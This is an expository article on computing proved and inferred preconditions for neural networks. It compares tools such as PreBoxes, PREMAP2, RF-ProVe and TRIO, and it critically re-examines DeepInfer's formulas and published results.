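A program can compute a precondition from the network, so that an engineer does not have to write one herself. She supplies a postcondition and a range for each input, and the program searches those ranges for regions where it can prove the postcondition. These programs work best on networks with a few measured inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, and much less well on networks that take whole images. For most ordinary networks they compute only a sufficient precondition, because computing the exact one takes too long.

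### Why the exact precondition is out of reach

The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network's input space can grow exponentially because each piece corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units. The two-input example from earlier has only two pieces because only one of its two ReLUs switches. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of them match no input, but a program that computes the exact precondition has to find out which ones do. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of patterns is a problem even for small networks.

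Marzari and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that any method can be fast for every network, even one that avoids going through the patterns. They proved that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete when each input can take finitely many values. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting a puzzle's solutions, when any single solution is easy to check. In the puzzle 3-SAT, for example, a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Katz and colleagues had already shown how to turn any such formula into a network and a property. Marzari and colleagues observed that each solution of the formula then corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

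The result also applies to preconditions. If a program could quickly list the exact precondition as separate boxes, one could count the violations by subtracting the number of inputs in the boxes from the total number of inputs.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be easy. But in practice, the exact counting method in the same paper fails on even moderately large networks. It uses a verifier to check whether a region contains a violation, and then whether it contains an input that meets the property. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Along a sloping boundary, some of the halves always contain both kinds of input, so the cutting continues down to the smallest step between input values.

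In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) ran an exact method on the networks of VCAS, another collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The method took an average of 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, and returned 131 polytopes. PREMAP covered 91% of the preimage in 13 seconds with 15 polytopes.

### Guessing boxes and checking them

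PreBoxes, the tool by Liu and colleagues, first generates candidate boxes with methods that need little computation, then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that they are preconditions. The two-input example, with both inputs between 0 and 2 and the postcondition f ≥ 2, is small enough to follow by hand.

PreBoxes first adds layers to the network that turn its output into a single signed number, positive where the postcondition holds and negative where it fails. In the example this number is f − 2, and zero is also acceptable because the postcondition allows f = 2. If a postcondition joins two requirements with "and", the added layers compute a signed number for each and take the smaller, and for "or" they take the larger. For instance, the ACAS Xu postcondition that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score holds if at least one other score is lower, so the added layers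 compute how far each other score lies below that of "clear of conflict" and output the largest difference. The earlier tools that Liu and colleagues compared with PreBoxes accepted only requirements joined by "and".

Next, PreBoxes splits the input space into equal boxes. Four divisions per input give 16 squares with sides of 0.5. PreBoxes then runs the network on points along the edges of each square and drops the square if any point is bad. Five squares remain.

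A dropped square contains a bad input, so the whole square can't be a sufficient precondition. Sampling doesn't prove that a surviving square is one, because bad inputs could lie between the sampled points. The sampling gets sparser as the number of input dimensions grows. In one ACAS Xu experiment with five-dimensional boxes, Liu and colleagues used between 37 and 57 points per box, including the 32 corners.

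PreBoxes now merges the survivors to save work. It first extends each surviving square towards lower values of one input, here x₂, and then in both directions along the other input, as long as the enlarged box contains only survivors. The five squares yield three candidates:

- [1, 2] × [1, 2]
- [0.5, 2] × [1.5, 2]
- [1, 2] × [1, 1.5]

The verifier proves the largest candidate first, then the second. PreBoxes skips the third because it lies inside the first. PreBoxes therefore calls the verifier twice, instead of the 16 times the original squares would have needed. The two proved boxes cover 83% of the exact precondition.

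When the verifier refutes a candidate or cannot decide, PreBoxes samples random points inside the candidate. If enough of them are good, it splits the candidate again, either evenly or around the verifier's counterexample, and repeats the procedure on each part.

All the steps before the verifier are heuristics, apart from the added layers, which are exact. The result is still proved because it contains only boxes that the verifier has passed. A bad guess can waste time or reduce coverage. In the example, the sloping edge cuts two squares in half. PreBoxes drops both after the sampling and never returns to them, so further rounds would not raise coverage above 83%. A starting grid of 64 squares would raise it to 92%.

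The separate check matters in practice. Liu and colleagues found that a box from an earlier method, Uniform, crossed several class boundaries, although every input in it was supposed to have the same label. PreBoxes' guarantee depends on its verifier, including how the verifier handles rounding.

### How much PreBoxes covers

Liu and colleagues compared PreBoxes with PreimageAppro, the 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that became PREMAP. One test used CartPole, a standard control problem in which a network keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network's four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. The table gives the coverage ratio and the running time for two sets of input ranges.

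| Postcondition | Input ranges | PreBoxes | PreimageAppro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | large | 80.5% in 20.5 s | 0% in 2,131 s |
| Push left | small | 60.2% in 81 s | 75.2% in 81 s |
| Push right | large | 78.2% in 16 s | 0% in 2,692 s |
| Push right | small | 33.5% in 20 s | 75.4% in 20 s |

The large space has about 401,000 times the volume of the small one. PreimageAppro relies on linear approximations of the network, which become very loose over wide ranges, while PreBoxes starts by dividing the space.

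However, the large ranges include many states where a guarantee is rarely needed. They allow cart speeds of up to 100 units of length a second on a track 9.6 units long. In half of that space the cart moves at more than 50 units a second, fast enough to cross the track in under a fifth of a second, and it would hardly ever reach such a state under a working controller. The small ranges limit the speed to 1 unit a second, which is closer to ordinary balancing, and PreimageAppro covered more there.

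On ACAS Xu, Liu and colleagues tried four simple properties on two networks each, allowing ten minutes for each of the eight cases. PreBoxes found a precondition in every case, with coverage between 5% and 34%. PreimageAppro found none in five cases and covered 50% to 63% in the other three. An engineer with both tools would benefit from running both and taking the union of the results, since the union of two sufficient preconditions is also sufficient.

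PreBoxes also handled more complicated properties of ACAS Xu, with all five inputs free to vary over their full ranges. Liu and colleagues allowed an hour for each case and tried each property on two networks:

| Postcondition | Coverage, first network | Coverage, second network |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| The advisory is not a strong turn | 40.2% | 7.6% |
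| The advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 37.6% | 5.6% |
| "Clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | 46.9% | 43.0% |

The second row shows the advantage over a plain yes-or-no verifier. Katz and colleagues' verifier timed out on this property, so it gave no guarantee. A run-time monitor can use a proof that covers 40% of the good inputs, or even 8%. But a monitor based on the first row would reject about 99 of every 100 good inputs if they were spread evenly.

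The coverage ratio is a better guide to size than the average side length of the boxes, which Liu and colleagues use to argue that even the low figures represent sizeable regions. Their average combines feet, radians and feet per second across the five inputs, so the distance to the other aircraft, which ranges over 60,760 feet, dominates it. A box that covered every distance but only a single direction, heading and pair of speeds would have an average side of 12,152, out of a possible 12,635, but zero volume.

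The third set of tests measured how coverage and computation time change as more inputs vary. It used the NN4Sys networks, which estimate how many rows a database query will return and use the smooth sigmoid activation function as well as ReLUs. On one network, coverage fell from 99.9% with four varying inputs to 98.9% with five and 93.1% with six, while the time rose from 9 seconds to 36 and then 183. On the other, coverage fell from 70.1% to 60.6% and then 55.2%, and the six-input case took half an hour.

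Liu and colleagues name two limits of PreBoxes. It needs a bounded range for every input, which is rarely a problem because sensors have limits too. The more serious limit is that it scales poorly with the number of inputs. In these tests it divided each input range into five parts, which makes 15,625 boxes for six inputs. Dividing the inputs the same way for a 784-pixel image would make about 10^548 boxes.

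### Linear bounds and sloping sides

PREMAP computes preconditions without guessing. It replaces the network with a simpler function whose output provably never exceeds the network's, then derives the precondition from that function. Björklund and colleagues describe the method and extend it as PREMAP2.

The simpler function comes from bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose that the number z entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Then

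αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the two-input example, the first ReLU never switches. The second receives z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −2 and 2, so its output is at most z/2 + 1. The network subtracts this output, which gives a lower bound for f:

f(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1

The function f is at least 2 wherever the right-hand side is at least 2. The latter condition simplifies to x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6, which holds on a triangle of area two thirds at the top of the square. The triangle's coverage ratio is 44%, lower than that of the largest single box.

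PREMAP then splits the space by whether the second ReLU is active. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit passes its input on and f equals 2x₂. Where x₁ < x₂, the unit outputs zero and f equals x₁ + x₂. Neither case needs an approximation any more, so after this single split the two pieces together make up the exact precondition, which no finite number of boxes can do.

Larger networks have many units that switch. PREMAP looks for the part of the space where its region misses the most good inputs, splits that part on one neuron and recomputes the bounds. It also adjusts α in each bound to make the region as large as possible. A user can stop it at any time and still have a valid sufficient precondition. PREMAP proves that the region is sufficient but estimates its coverage ratio from random points. PREMAP2 adds a confidence interval to this estimate. With 2,000 points, the interval was less than one percentage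 point wide for most tasks.

Splitting on neurons suits networks with many inputs, because each split makes two parts regardless of the number of inputs, but the resulting conditions are harder to read. A box can limit the cart's speed to between −1 and 1, which an engineer can discuss with whoever builds the cart. A polytope limits a weighted sum of speed, angle and position. After a split on a hidden neuron, the condition also refers to the network's internal state, so, like an activation pattern, it suits a run-time monitor better than a contract with a supplier.

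### What PREMAP2 gained

The choice of neuron for each split has a large effect on the speed. PREMAP preferred neurons that divided its sample points evenly. Björklund and colleagues found that it was better to pick the neurons with the loosest bounds, and this change contributed most to the improvement. They compared the two versions on five control networks, with a limit of ten minutes:

| Task | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
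|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 91.5% in 0.9 s | 100% in 0.2 s |
| VCAS | 90.5% in 3.9 s | 96.4% in 0.8 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
| CartPole | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

They claim a speed-up of at least ten times on these tasks. The table supports that for the spacecraft and CartPole, but the first two tasks ran only four to five times faster. The CartPole comparison also favors the new version, because they made both tools split on neurons, and the older one may do better there when it splits on inputs. Indeed, Marzari and colleagues ran PREMAP on a different computer with the same range of turning speeds and got 75.5% coverage in 32 seconds.

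PREMAP2 can also handle some image problems, such as patch attacks, in which a sticker, graffiti or a beam of light changes part of a picture. Björklund and colleagues placed a rectangle of between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of traffic signs and let the pixels in it take any colour. The task was to find colour patterns in the rectangle for which the network still gave the right label, and to cover 90% of them within ten minutes.

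For a fully connected network, PREMAP completed 32% of the harder cases and PREMAP2 completed 79%. For a convolutional network, the type normally used for images, they completed 30% and 68%. These increases are smaller than the threefold rise reported in the introduction: PREMAP2 completed about two and a half times as many cases as PREMAP for the first network, and slightly less than that for the second. Patches near the centre of the picture, where the sign is, took the longest.

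These are still small problems for computer vision. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch has between 27 and 108 free inputs, and the rest of the picture's 3,072 inputs stay fixed. The resulting precondition covers versions of one photograph that differ only inside one patch.

A high coverage ratio is also less reassuring for patches than it sounds. Suppose the network reads the sign correctly under 99% of all patterns and PREMAP2 has proved this for nine tenths of them. An attacker will search for one of the 1% that the network misreads rather than pick a pattern at random. Protection against attackers therefore requires a proof for every pattern, which an ordinary verifier can attempt directly. The coverage ratio is more useful for comparing parts of a picture or different networks, and Björklund and colleagues use it to find the regions on which a prediction depends.

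PREMAP2 worked better on a smaller example, which involves out-of-distribution inputs. The network takes two inputs, has two hidden layers of 200 units, and has an extra output for unfamiliar points. On an ordinary processor, PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to find a sufficient precondition that covers 90% of the points the network accepts as familiar. It took another 2.9 seconds to find a necessary precondition at most 10% larger than the exact one. On the same network, INVPROP (Kotha and colleagues, 2023) took 12 seconds on a graphics processor to find a necessary precondition 14% larger than the exact one. INVPROP can't compute sufficient preconditions.

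### Enclosing the bad inputs

Over-approximations such as INVPROP's can include bad inputs, so Liu and colleagues rule them out for their purpose. But an engineer can still get a guarantee by over-approximating the set of inputs that lead to a bad output. Every input outside the over-approximation must then lead to a good output.

In the two-input example, the bad inputs are those with f < 2. The smallest box around them is the whole square, which leaves nothing outside. The smallest convex shape around them has an upper edge that runs straight from (0, 2) to (2, 1). The triangle above that edge contains only good inputs and has an area of 1, which covers 67% of the exact precondition, the same as the best single box.

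The out-of-distribution example works this way too, because the points outside the necessary precondition for "familiar" form a sufficient precondition for a warning. So when a property and its opposite are both easy to state, the two kinds of method differ less than they seem to.

### Accepting a small chance of error

Marzari and colleagues' RF-ProVe trades certainty for speed. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to separate the good inputs from the bad. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sampled input was good.

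A box may look clean only because few of the points fell inside it. If it has too few, RF-ProVe draws new random points in the box and discards the box if even one of them is bad. The number of points needed is

n = ln δ / ln R

where R is the share of the box that should be good and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. Marzari and colleagues set R to 99.5% and δ to 0.1%, which gives 1,379 points. The reasoning is short. If less than 99.5% of a box is good, each random point has a chance below 0.995 of being good, and the chance that all 1,379 are good is below 0.995¹³⁷⁹, or about 0.1%.

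The probability in this guarantee is the chance that an unlucky draw of test points makes a bad box look good. RF-ProVe draws these points uniformly at random from the box, and the probability does not describe the inputs that the system will receive in use. The 99.5% is a share of the box's volume, so, like a violation rate, it may differ from the share of good outputs in use. Engineers could instead draw the test points from recorded operation. The same arithmetic would then apply to the inputs in use, as long as later inputs came from the same source.

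The 0.1% also applies to each box separately. If the trees proposed 1,000 boxes that all fell just short of the required share, about one of them would pass by chance. To have the same confidence in all the boxes at once, the tool would need more points for each. A theorem about coverage assumes that the exact precondition consists of separate boxes of a minimum size, which is false if the precondition has a sloping edge. In practice, Marzari and colleagues estimate coverage by sampling, which is also the method used for the other tools.

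In return, the method is fast and its results are compact:

| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 66 regions, 75.5% in 32 s | 22 regions, 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97 regions, 75.1% in 85 s | 42 regions, 75.6% in 59 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 1,002 regions, 78.7% in 656 s | 136 regions, 90.1% in 66 s |

About 0.3% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned was bad in each of these tasks, which is within the limit. Without the additional test points, the share rose to about 3.5% in the last two tasks.

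An engineer doesn't have to accept even the 0.3%. She could run a verifier on the 136 regions and keep those that pass, using RF-ProVe as the guessing step in a tool like PreBoxes.

### Networks built to have exact preconditions

The hardness results apply to ordinary ReLU networks, and a designer can choose a different kind of model. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, propose one called TRIO, whose exact preconditions are available almost immediately after training. Its output is

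F(x) = min over r of [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))]

The distance from the input x to the centre of component r is dᵣ(x), measured so that points at the same distance form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. The function φᵣ starts at zero and always rises with distance. It may itself be a neural network.

A small case with one input shows why this helps. Let

F(x) = min(|x − 1|, 0.5 + 2|x − 4|)

and let the postcondition be F ≤ 1. The minimum is at most 1 exactly when at least one of the two parts is. The first part is at most 1 for x between 0 and 2, and the second for x between 3.75 and 4.25. These two intervals are the exact precondition. With more inputs the intervals become ellipses, and there is never more than one per component, however complicated φᵣ may be.

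Hess and Feuerriegel compared TRIO with PREMAP2 on a standard test function with two inputs. PREMAP2, running on an ordinary network trained for the same function, took 228 seconds to reach 80% coverage. TRIO computed its complete precondition in 0.01 seconds.

The comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't directly help someone who already has a trained ReLU network and needs a precondition for it. TRIO's form also restricts the postcondition to "the output is at most g". TRIO can approximate any continuous function, but the number of components may become a problem. At the guaranteed rate, halving the error can take 4 times as many components with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten.

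Hess and Feuerriegel point out that "exact" here refers to the trained model, not the function it was meant to learn. They could measure the difference because they knew the true function. TRIO's region and the true one overlapped on 96% of the area that either covers. In the remaining 4%, the model and the true function disagree about whether the value is low enough, which no proof about the model could have revealed.

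### From a proved output to a safe system

The CartPole preconditions guarantee that the network will push left in certain states, but not that pushing left keeps the pole upright. Proving the latter would require a postcondition that describes what happens to the cart and pole at every step after the push.

Clement and colleagues compute preconditions of this stronger kind. They train a second network, V, and use V(x) ≤ 0 as the precondition on the system's state x. A verifier then has to prove that every state meeting the precondition is safe, and that a simple backup controller takes the system from any such state to a next state that also meets it. The postcondition of each step is then the precondition of the next, as in Hoare's rule for programs in sequence, so the system stays safe for as long as the backup controller runs.

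To train V, they use the same kind of decision trees as RF-ProVe to find regions where the two requirements fail. They take states from those regions, check each one exactly and use the results to correct V. Errors in the trees only waste time, because a verifier produces the final proof. For a robot arm that must not hit a wall, the proved region covered 70% of the truly safe starting states, compared with 49% for an earlier training method. The average time fell from 133 minutes to 29. On CartPole the coverage stayed at about 45%, which they attribute to boxes fitting curved boundaries poorly.

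They also tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The car follows its usual controller while the next predicted state meets the precondition, and otherwise switches to the backup controller or brakes. In a simulator with sensor errors and a steering delay, the car crashed in all five runs with the usual controller alone and in none with the protection. Five runs is a small sample, since a system that crashed 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all five without a crash.

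The backup controller, to which the proof applies, crashed in four of the five runs when used on its own. The proof guarantees safety if the car starts inside the proved region, if it moves as the verified model predicts, and if the free space on either side of it stays constant. At least one of these conditions must have failed in each of the four runs. The verified model did not include the steering delay, and the width of the free space changes when a car approaches an obstacle. The proof covered a network and a region of its inputs, but it could not establish whether the simulated car would stay within that region.

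## Preconditions inferred without proof

PreBoxes keeps a candidate box only if a verifier has proved it, but DeepInfer, a tool for yes-or-no classifiers, does not prove the preconditions it infers. *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) introduced DeepInfer to decide whether to trust the network's prediction for each new input. The tool works backwards from a wanted output to a bound on each input feature, using a few formulas instead of a search. It takes violations of the bounds as a sign that the prediction is wrong. *When should you trust a model's prediction on new data?* (2024), an announcement from the researchers' laboratory, describes the bounds as conditions an input should meet "for the model's prediction to be relied on".

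The paper presents the formulas as rules for computing Dijkstra's weakest precondition. The rules are short enough to test by hand on small networks.

### From the output back to the data

DeepInfer starts from a postcondition that limits the network's output y. Ahmed and colleagues call this postcondition a prediction interval and set it to "≥ 0.95" in their experiments. Suppose the output is a score between 0 and 1 for whether a patient has diabetes. Taken literally, y ≥ 0.95 then selects the patients with a confident positive prediction. It leaves out a healthy patient with a score of 0.02, although that prediction is correct.

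DeepInfer has one rule for undoing each kind of activation function. In the table, x is a layer's input, W is its weight matrix, b is its bias vector, and n is the bound on its output. The symbol ⋈ stands for the postcondition's comparison, such as ≥.

| Activation function | Condition on the layer's input |
|---|---|
| Linear (no change) | x ⋈ γn − b |
| ReLU | x ⋈ γn − b and x ⋈ −γb |
| Sigmoid | x ⋈ γ ln(n / (1 − n)) − b |
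| Tanh | x ⋈ γ · ½ ln((n − 1) / (n + 1)) − b |

The sigmoid function turns any number t into 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which lies between 0 and 1, and the logarithm in the sigmoid rule reverses this calculation. For n = 0.95 the logarithm is 2.94, so a sigmoid's output is at least 0.95 exactly when its input is at least 2.94. The tanh rule probably contains a misprint, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number for every n between −1 and 1, the range of tanh's outputs.

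The matrix γ reverses the multiplication by W. Most weight matrices have no ordinary inverse because they are not square, so DeepInfer uses the least-squares inverse

γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

which finds the x for which Wx comes closest to n. The condition on one layer's input becomes the postcondition of the layer before it, and so on back to the data. The result is a separate bound for each feature, such as a patient's age or glucose level.

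### Counterexamples to the rules

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no constants:

y₁ = x₁ − x₂

y₂ = x₁ + x₂

Let the postcondition be that both outputs are at least 1. The weight matrix is W = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], and γ works out as half of Wᵀ, so γ(1, 1) = (1, 0). The linear rule therefore gives

x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0

The input (1, 5) meets this condition, but the outputs are −4 and 6. The input (2, −0.5) violates it, but the outputs, 2.5 and 1.5, are both acceptable. The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary.

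The least-squares step works here, since the point (1, 0) gives outputs of exactly 1 and 1. The mistake is to assume that both outputs stay at 1 or above when either input rises, because raising x₂ lowers y₁. The exact precondition is x₁ ≥ 1 + |x₂|, a wedge that opens to the right from (1, 0). The rule's region is a quarter of the plane with its corner at the same point, and half of it lies outside the wedge.

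A negative weight can reverse the condition. For y = −x and the postcondition y ≥ 1, the exact precondition is x ≤ −1, but the rule gives x ≥ −1, which overlaps with it only at x = −1.

The rules also subtract the constants at the wrong step. Undoing Wx + b requires subtracting b before reversing the weights, but the rules subtract it afterwards. Consider the one-number network max(0, 2x + 1) with the postcondition "at least 7", for which the exact precondition is x ≥ 3. The ReLU rule gives x ≥ 7/2 − 1 = 2.5, but at 2.5 the output is 6. For "at most 7", the rule requires both x ≤ 2.5 and x ≤ −0.5, so it accepts only inputs for which the network outputs 0.

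The formula for γ also requires WᵀW to have an inverse, which is impossible when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The paper's worked example has three layers, which map 8 inputs to 12 outputs, 12 to 8, and 8 to 1, so the formula fails for the last two. The software must therefore use something other than the printed formula, perhaps a generalised inverse, which exists for every matrix.

In the same example, the first two layers have linear activations, so the input to the final sigmoid is a weighted sum of the eight features plus a constant. The exact precondition for y ≥ 0.95 is that this total is at least 2.94. A program could compute this condition instantly and check it with a single comparison. Separate bounds on the eight features cannot express it, because a high value of one feature can make up for a low value of another.

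Ahmed and colleagues write that a weakest precondition guarantees its postcondition, but they do not state a theorem that their rules compute weakest preconditions, and they do not pass the resulting bounds to a verifier. They refer to an appendix in the tool's online repository for the derivations. One counterexample is enough to refute the printed rules, so no derivation could make them sound.

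### From bounds to a verdict

DeepInfer does not reject an input simply because it breaks a bound. It first takes a validation set, which consists of examples outside the training data, and counts for each feature how many examples break its bound. The average of these counts over all features is the threshold V. DeepInfer then counts violations in the new data in the same way. M is the number of features whose count is at most V, and L is the number of features whose count is higher. The verdict is

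- "correct" if no feature's count is higher than V, or if L < V < M
- "incorrect" if M < V < L
- "uncertain" if L = V = M

These comparisons are between a number of examples (V) and numbers of features (M and L). PD1, one of the paper's diabetes networks, has eight features and produced 192 violations on 153 test patients, an average of 24 per feature. If V is about 24, none of the comparisons with V can hold, because M and L are at most eight. A new patient also adds at most one violation per feature, so no count would exceed V and the verdict would be "correct" for everyone. Yet the paper lists 43 "incorrect" verdicts for PD1. The program that produced the results must therefore differ from the printed procedure.

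### The headline figures

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks, mostly from the data-sharing site Kaggle and from earlier research on fairness. The networks make yes-or-no predictions from four datasets: Pima Diabetes, House Price, Bank Customer and German Credit. They mainly compared DeepInfer with SelfChecker, a tool that assesses a prediction by how closely the values in the network's hidden layers resemble those for the training data.

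For networks of "higher accuracy", DeepInfer has a reported recall of 0.98 and F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. Recall is the share of the network's correct predictions that the tool accepts, so a tool that accepts every prediction has a recall of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Neither figure directly measures how many wrong predictions the tool catches, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know.

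All the paper's headline averages match the averages of its detailed results over just five of the 29 networks: PD1, HP2, BM1, GC1 and GC4. BM5 would fit equally well in place of BM1. The last column of the table shows the F1 score of a tool that always answers "correct".

| Network | Wrong predictions | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected | DeepInfer's F1 | F1 of always "correct" |
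|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD1 (diabetes) | 34 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HP2 (house prices) | 145 | 18 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| BM1 (bank customers) | 1,044 | 60 | 85 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GC1 (credit) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GC4 (credit) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

By this arithmetic, always answering "correct" would also score an average F1 of 0.84 on these five networks. Over all 29 networks, it would score 0.79, compared with 0.73 for DeepInfer.

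For PD1, DeepInfer accepted 33 of the 34 wrong predictions, a false-positive rate of 0.97. The network was wrong for 22.2% of all patients and for 21.9% of those whose predictions DeepInfer accepted, so a doctor would gain almost nothing from the check. DeepInfer's best result was on HP2, where 18 of the 20 predictions it rejected were wrong, but it still missed 127 errors. For ten of the twelve bank networks, DeepInfer rejected a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones.

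SelfChecker's low scores are also weak evidence for DeepInfer. Its recall and F1 are zero for two of the five networks, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it does not handle networks with a single output of this type. Its developers used it on image networks with a softmax layer. The comparison therefore partly measures whether SelfChecker fits the test networks.

DeepInfer took 0.66 to 3.46 seconds on average to process a whole test set, depending on the data, and SelfChecker took 3.61 to 5.73 seconds. DeepInfer was thus 1.7 to 5.5 times as fast, and the paper gives an average of 3.27. It also reports an average overhead of "0.22 sec", but this figure is the running time divided by the training time, so it has no unit.

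### Correlations across datasets

As evidence that the bounds matter, the paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions and one of 0.98 between satisfied bounds and right predictions. Each network contributes one data point, its totals over a whole test set, but the test sets differ greatly in size. DeepInfer checks every feature of every example, so it makes 1,224 checks for each diabetes network and 59,248 for each bank network. A larger test set produces more violations and more errors even if the two are unrelated.

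This effect is so strong that, across the 29 networks, the number of checks alone correlates with the number of wrong predictions at 0.99. That is higher than the correlation for violations, even though anyone can calculate the number of checks without running a network.

Recalculating the correlation within each dataset removes most of the effect of size:

| Data | Networks | Correlation between violations and wrong predictions |
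|---|---|---|
| All four datasets, as reported | 29 | 0.88 |
| Pima Diabetes | 4 | −0.73 |
| House Price | 4 | −0.90 |
| Bank Customer | 12 | −0.38 |
| German Credit | 9 | undefined, because every network made two errors |

A negative value means the networks with more violations made fewer errors. Groups of four are too small to support a conclusion, and twelve is also a small sample, but the strong positive relationship no longer appears. Even a high correlation across networks would not show that any one network tends to be wrong on the inputs that break its bounds.

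For two of the networks, meeting the bounds was a poor guide to whether the predictions were correct. All 153 patients met every bound for the diabetes network PD2, but it was wrong for 54 of them. The credit network GC4 was right for 198 of 200 applicants, even though 55% of the checks failed.

The paper's results tables also disagree with each other. One lists 108 predictions by PD1 that DeepInfer judged correct, and the other lists 151. For PD4 the numbers are 37 and 153. The tables match for only 11 of the 29 networks, including the nine credit networks. The published paper defines "ActTP" as the number of wrong predictions, but the values in that column are the numbers of correct ones. The definition in Ahmed and colleagues' preprint matches the values.

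### An attempt to repeat the results

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, reran DeepInfer with its developers' files and advice. They obtained the same verdict counts for the diabetes and house-price networks, but not for the bank and credit networks. They found that some scripts left out a branch of the code, and that the credit scripts read precomputed values from a file. DeepInfer's developers said the file was there because of random variation in the tool, but the replicators observed no such variation in their own runs. They gave up on reproducing the table that contains recall and F1.

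The credit results matter because GC1 and GC4 are two of the five rows that match the headline averages. DeepInfer accepted all 200 of each network's predictions in the original paper, but only 111 and 113 in the replication. Each network made 198 correct predictions, so recall can be at most 56% for GC1 and 57% for GC4, rather than 100%.

For the bank networks, even the number of correct predictions differs between the original paper and the replication. The original paper reports an accuracy of 81.1% for BM1 but only 1,072 correct predictions out of 2,116, which is 51%. Pinconschi and colleagues counted 1,713, or 81%, which matches the stated accuracy. The original paper's results for the bank networks, including those unfavorable to DeepInfer, therefore rest on a doubtful count of errors. With the replicators' counts of errors and violations, the correlation for the bank networks moves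 from −0.38 to about +0.1, which is still close to zero.

The replicators then compared DeepInfer, SelfChecker and Prophecy on a new split of the same data. Two of the four researchers had helped develop Prophecy, so they had no obvious reason to favour DeepInfer. They scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector of wrong predictions and 0 for random guessing. DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31.

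This result would be the best evidence for DeepInfer, but the underlying counts are inconsistent. In the paper, a true positive is a wrong prediction that the tool flags, so true positives can't outnumber errors. Yet the paper's table lists 21 true positives for PD1, which made only 16 errors on its 77 test patients. For BM1, it lists 597 true positives, but the network made only 202 errors.

In every row for DeepInfer, the false positives and missed errors add up to the network's total errors. By definition, the true positives and missed errors should add up to that total. Swapping the true and false positives removes the contradiction, but it lowers DeepInfer's average on these networks from 0.41 to about −0.05, which is no better than guessing. That the two counts were swapped is an inference from the table. Prophecy's rows have the same pattern, so the ranking of the tools is also uncertain.

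The replicators also adapted DeepInfer to a network that classifies small photographs. The original program could not process images, so they placed the bounds on one of the network's inner layers. The same exchange lowers the score on this network from 0.63 to 0.22. DeepInfer would then have flagged 76% of the wrong predictions, but also 49% of the correct ones. This is better than guessing, but a system that rejected about half of its correct predictions would need a very capable fallback. No further evaluation of DeepInfer seems to have appeared by October 2026.

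### Indicators and preconditions

DeepInfer's bounds are a heuristic indicator, a rule of thumb whose outcome may correlate with whether a prediction is correct. A single counterexample refutes a precondition, but an indicator can be useful despite many. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of its inputs, and an indicator accepts 80% of the inputs, on which the network is wrong only 1% of the time. The accepted errors make up 0.8% of all inputs, so the indicator rejects more than four fifths of the errors.

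An engineer can establish such figures only by comparing predictions with known answers. The figures hold for inputs from the same source as the test data, but can change when a hospital buys a new instrument or a bank attracts different customers. A proof still covers the new inputs if they meet the precondition.

In return, an indicator can be about whether a prediction is true, not only what the network will output. People can test an indicator directly against correct labels, even for tasks that nobody can define in a formula. An unproved indicator with good test results might therefore be more useful to a doctor than a proved precondition for the wrong property. However, DeepInfer's published results do not show that its bounds are a good indicator.

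Ahmed and colleagues have reasons for this approach. Deriving the bounds takes little more than multiplying matrices, and checking an input takes a comparison or two per feature. The bounds are also specific to a network, whereas conformance constraints, an earlier method, describe regularities in the training data and so are the same for every network trained on it. The procedure as printed uses the validation examples only to count violations, so it doesn't need correct labels for them.

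Like the boxes that PreBoxes computes, the bounds are easy to read, so a doctor can question a lower limit on glucose. However, a limit can mislead people who mistake it for the range in which the network works, and the counterexamples show that it may even point in the wrong direction.

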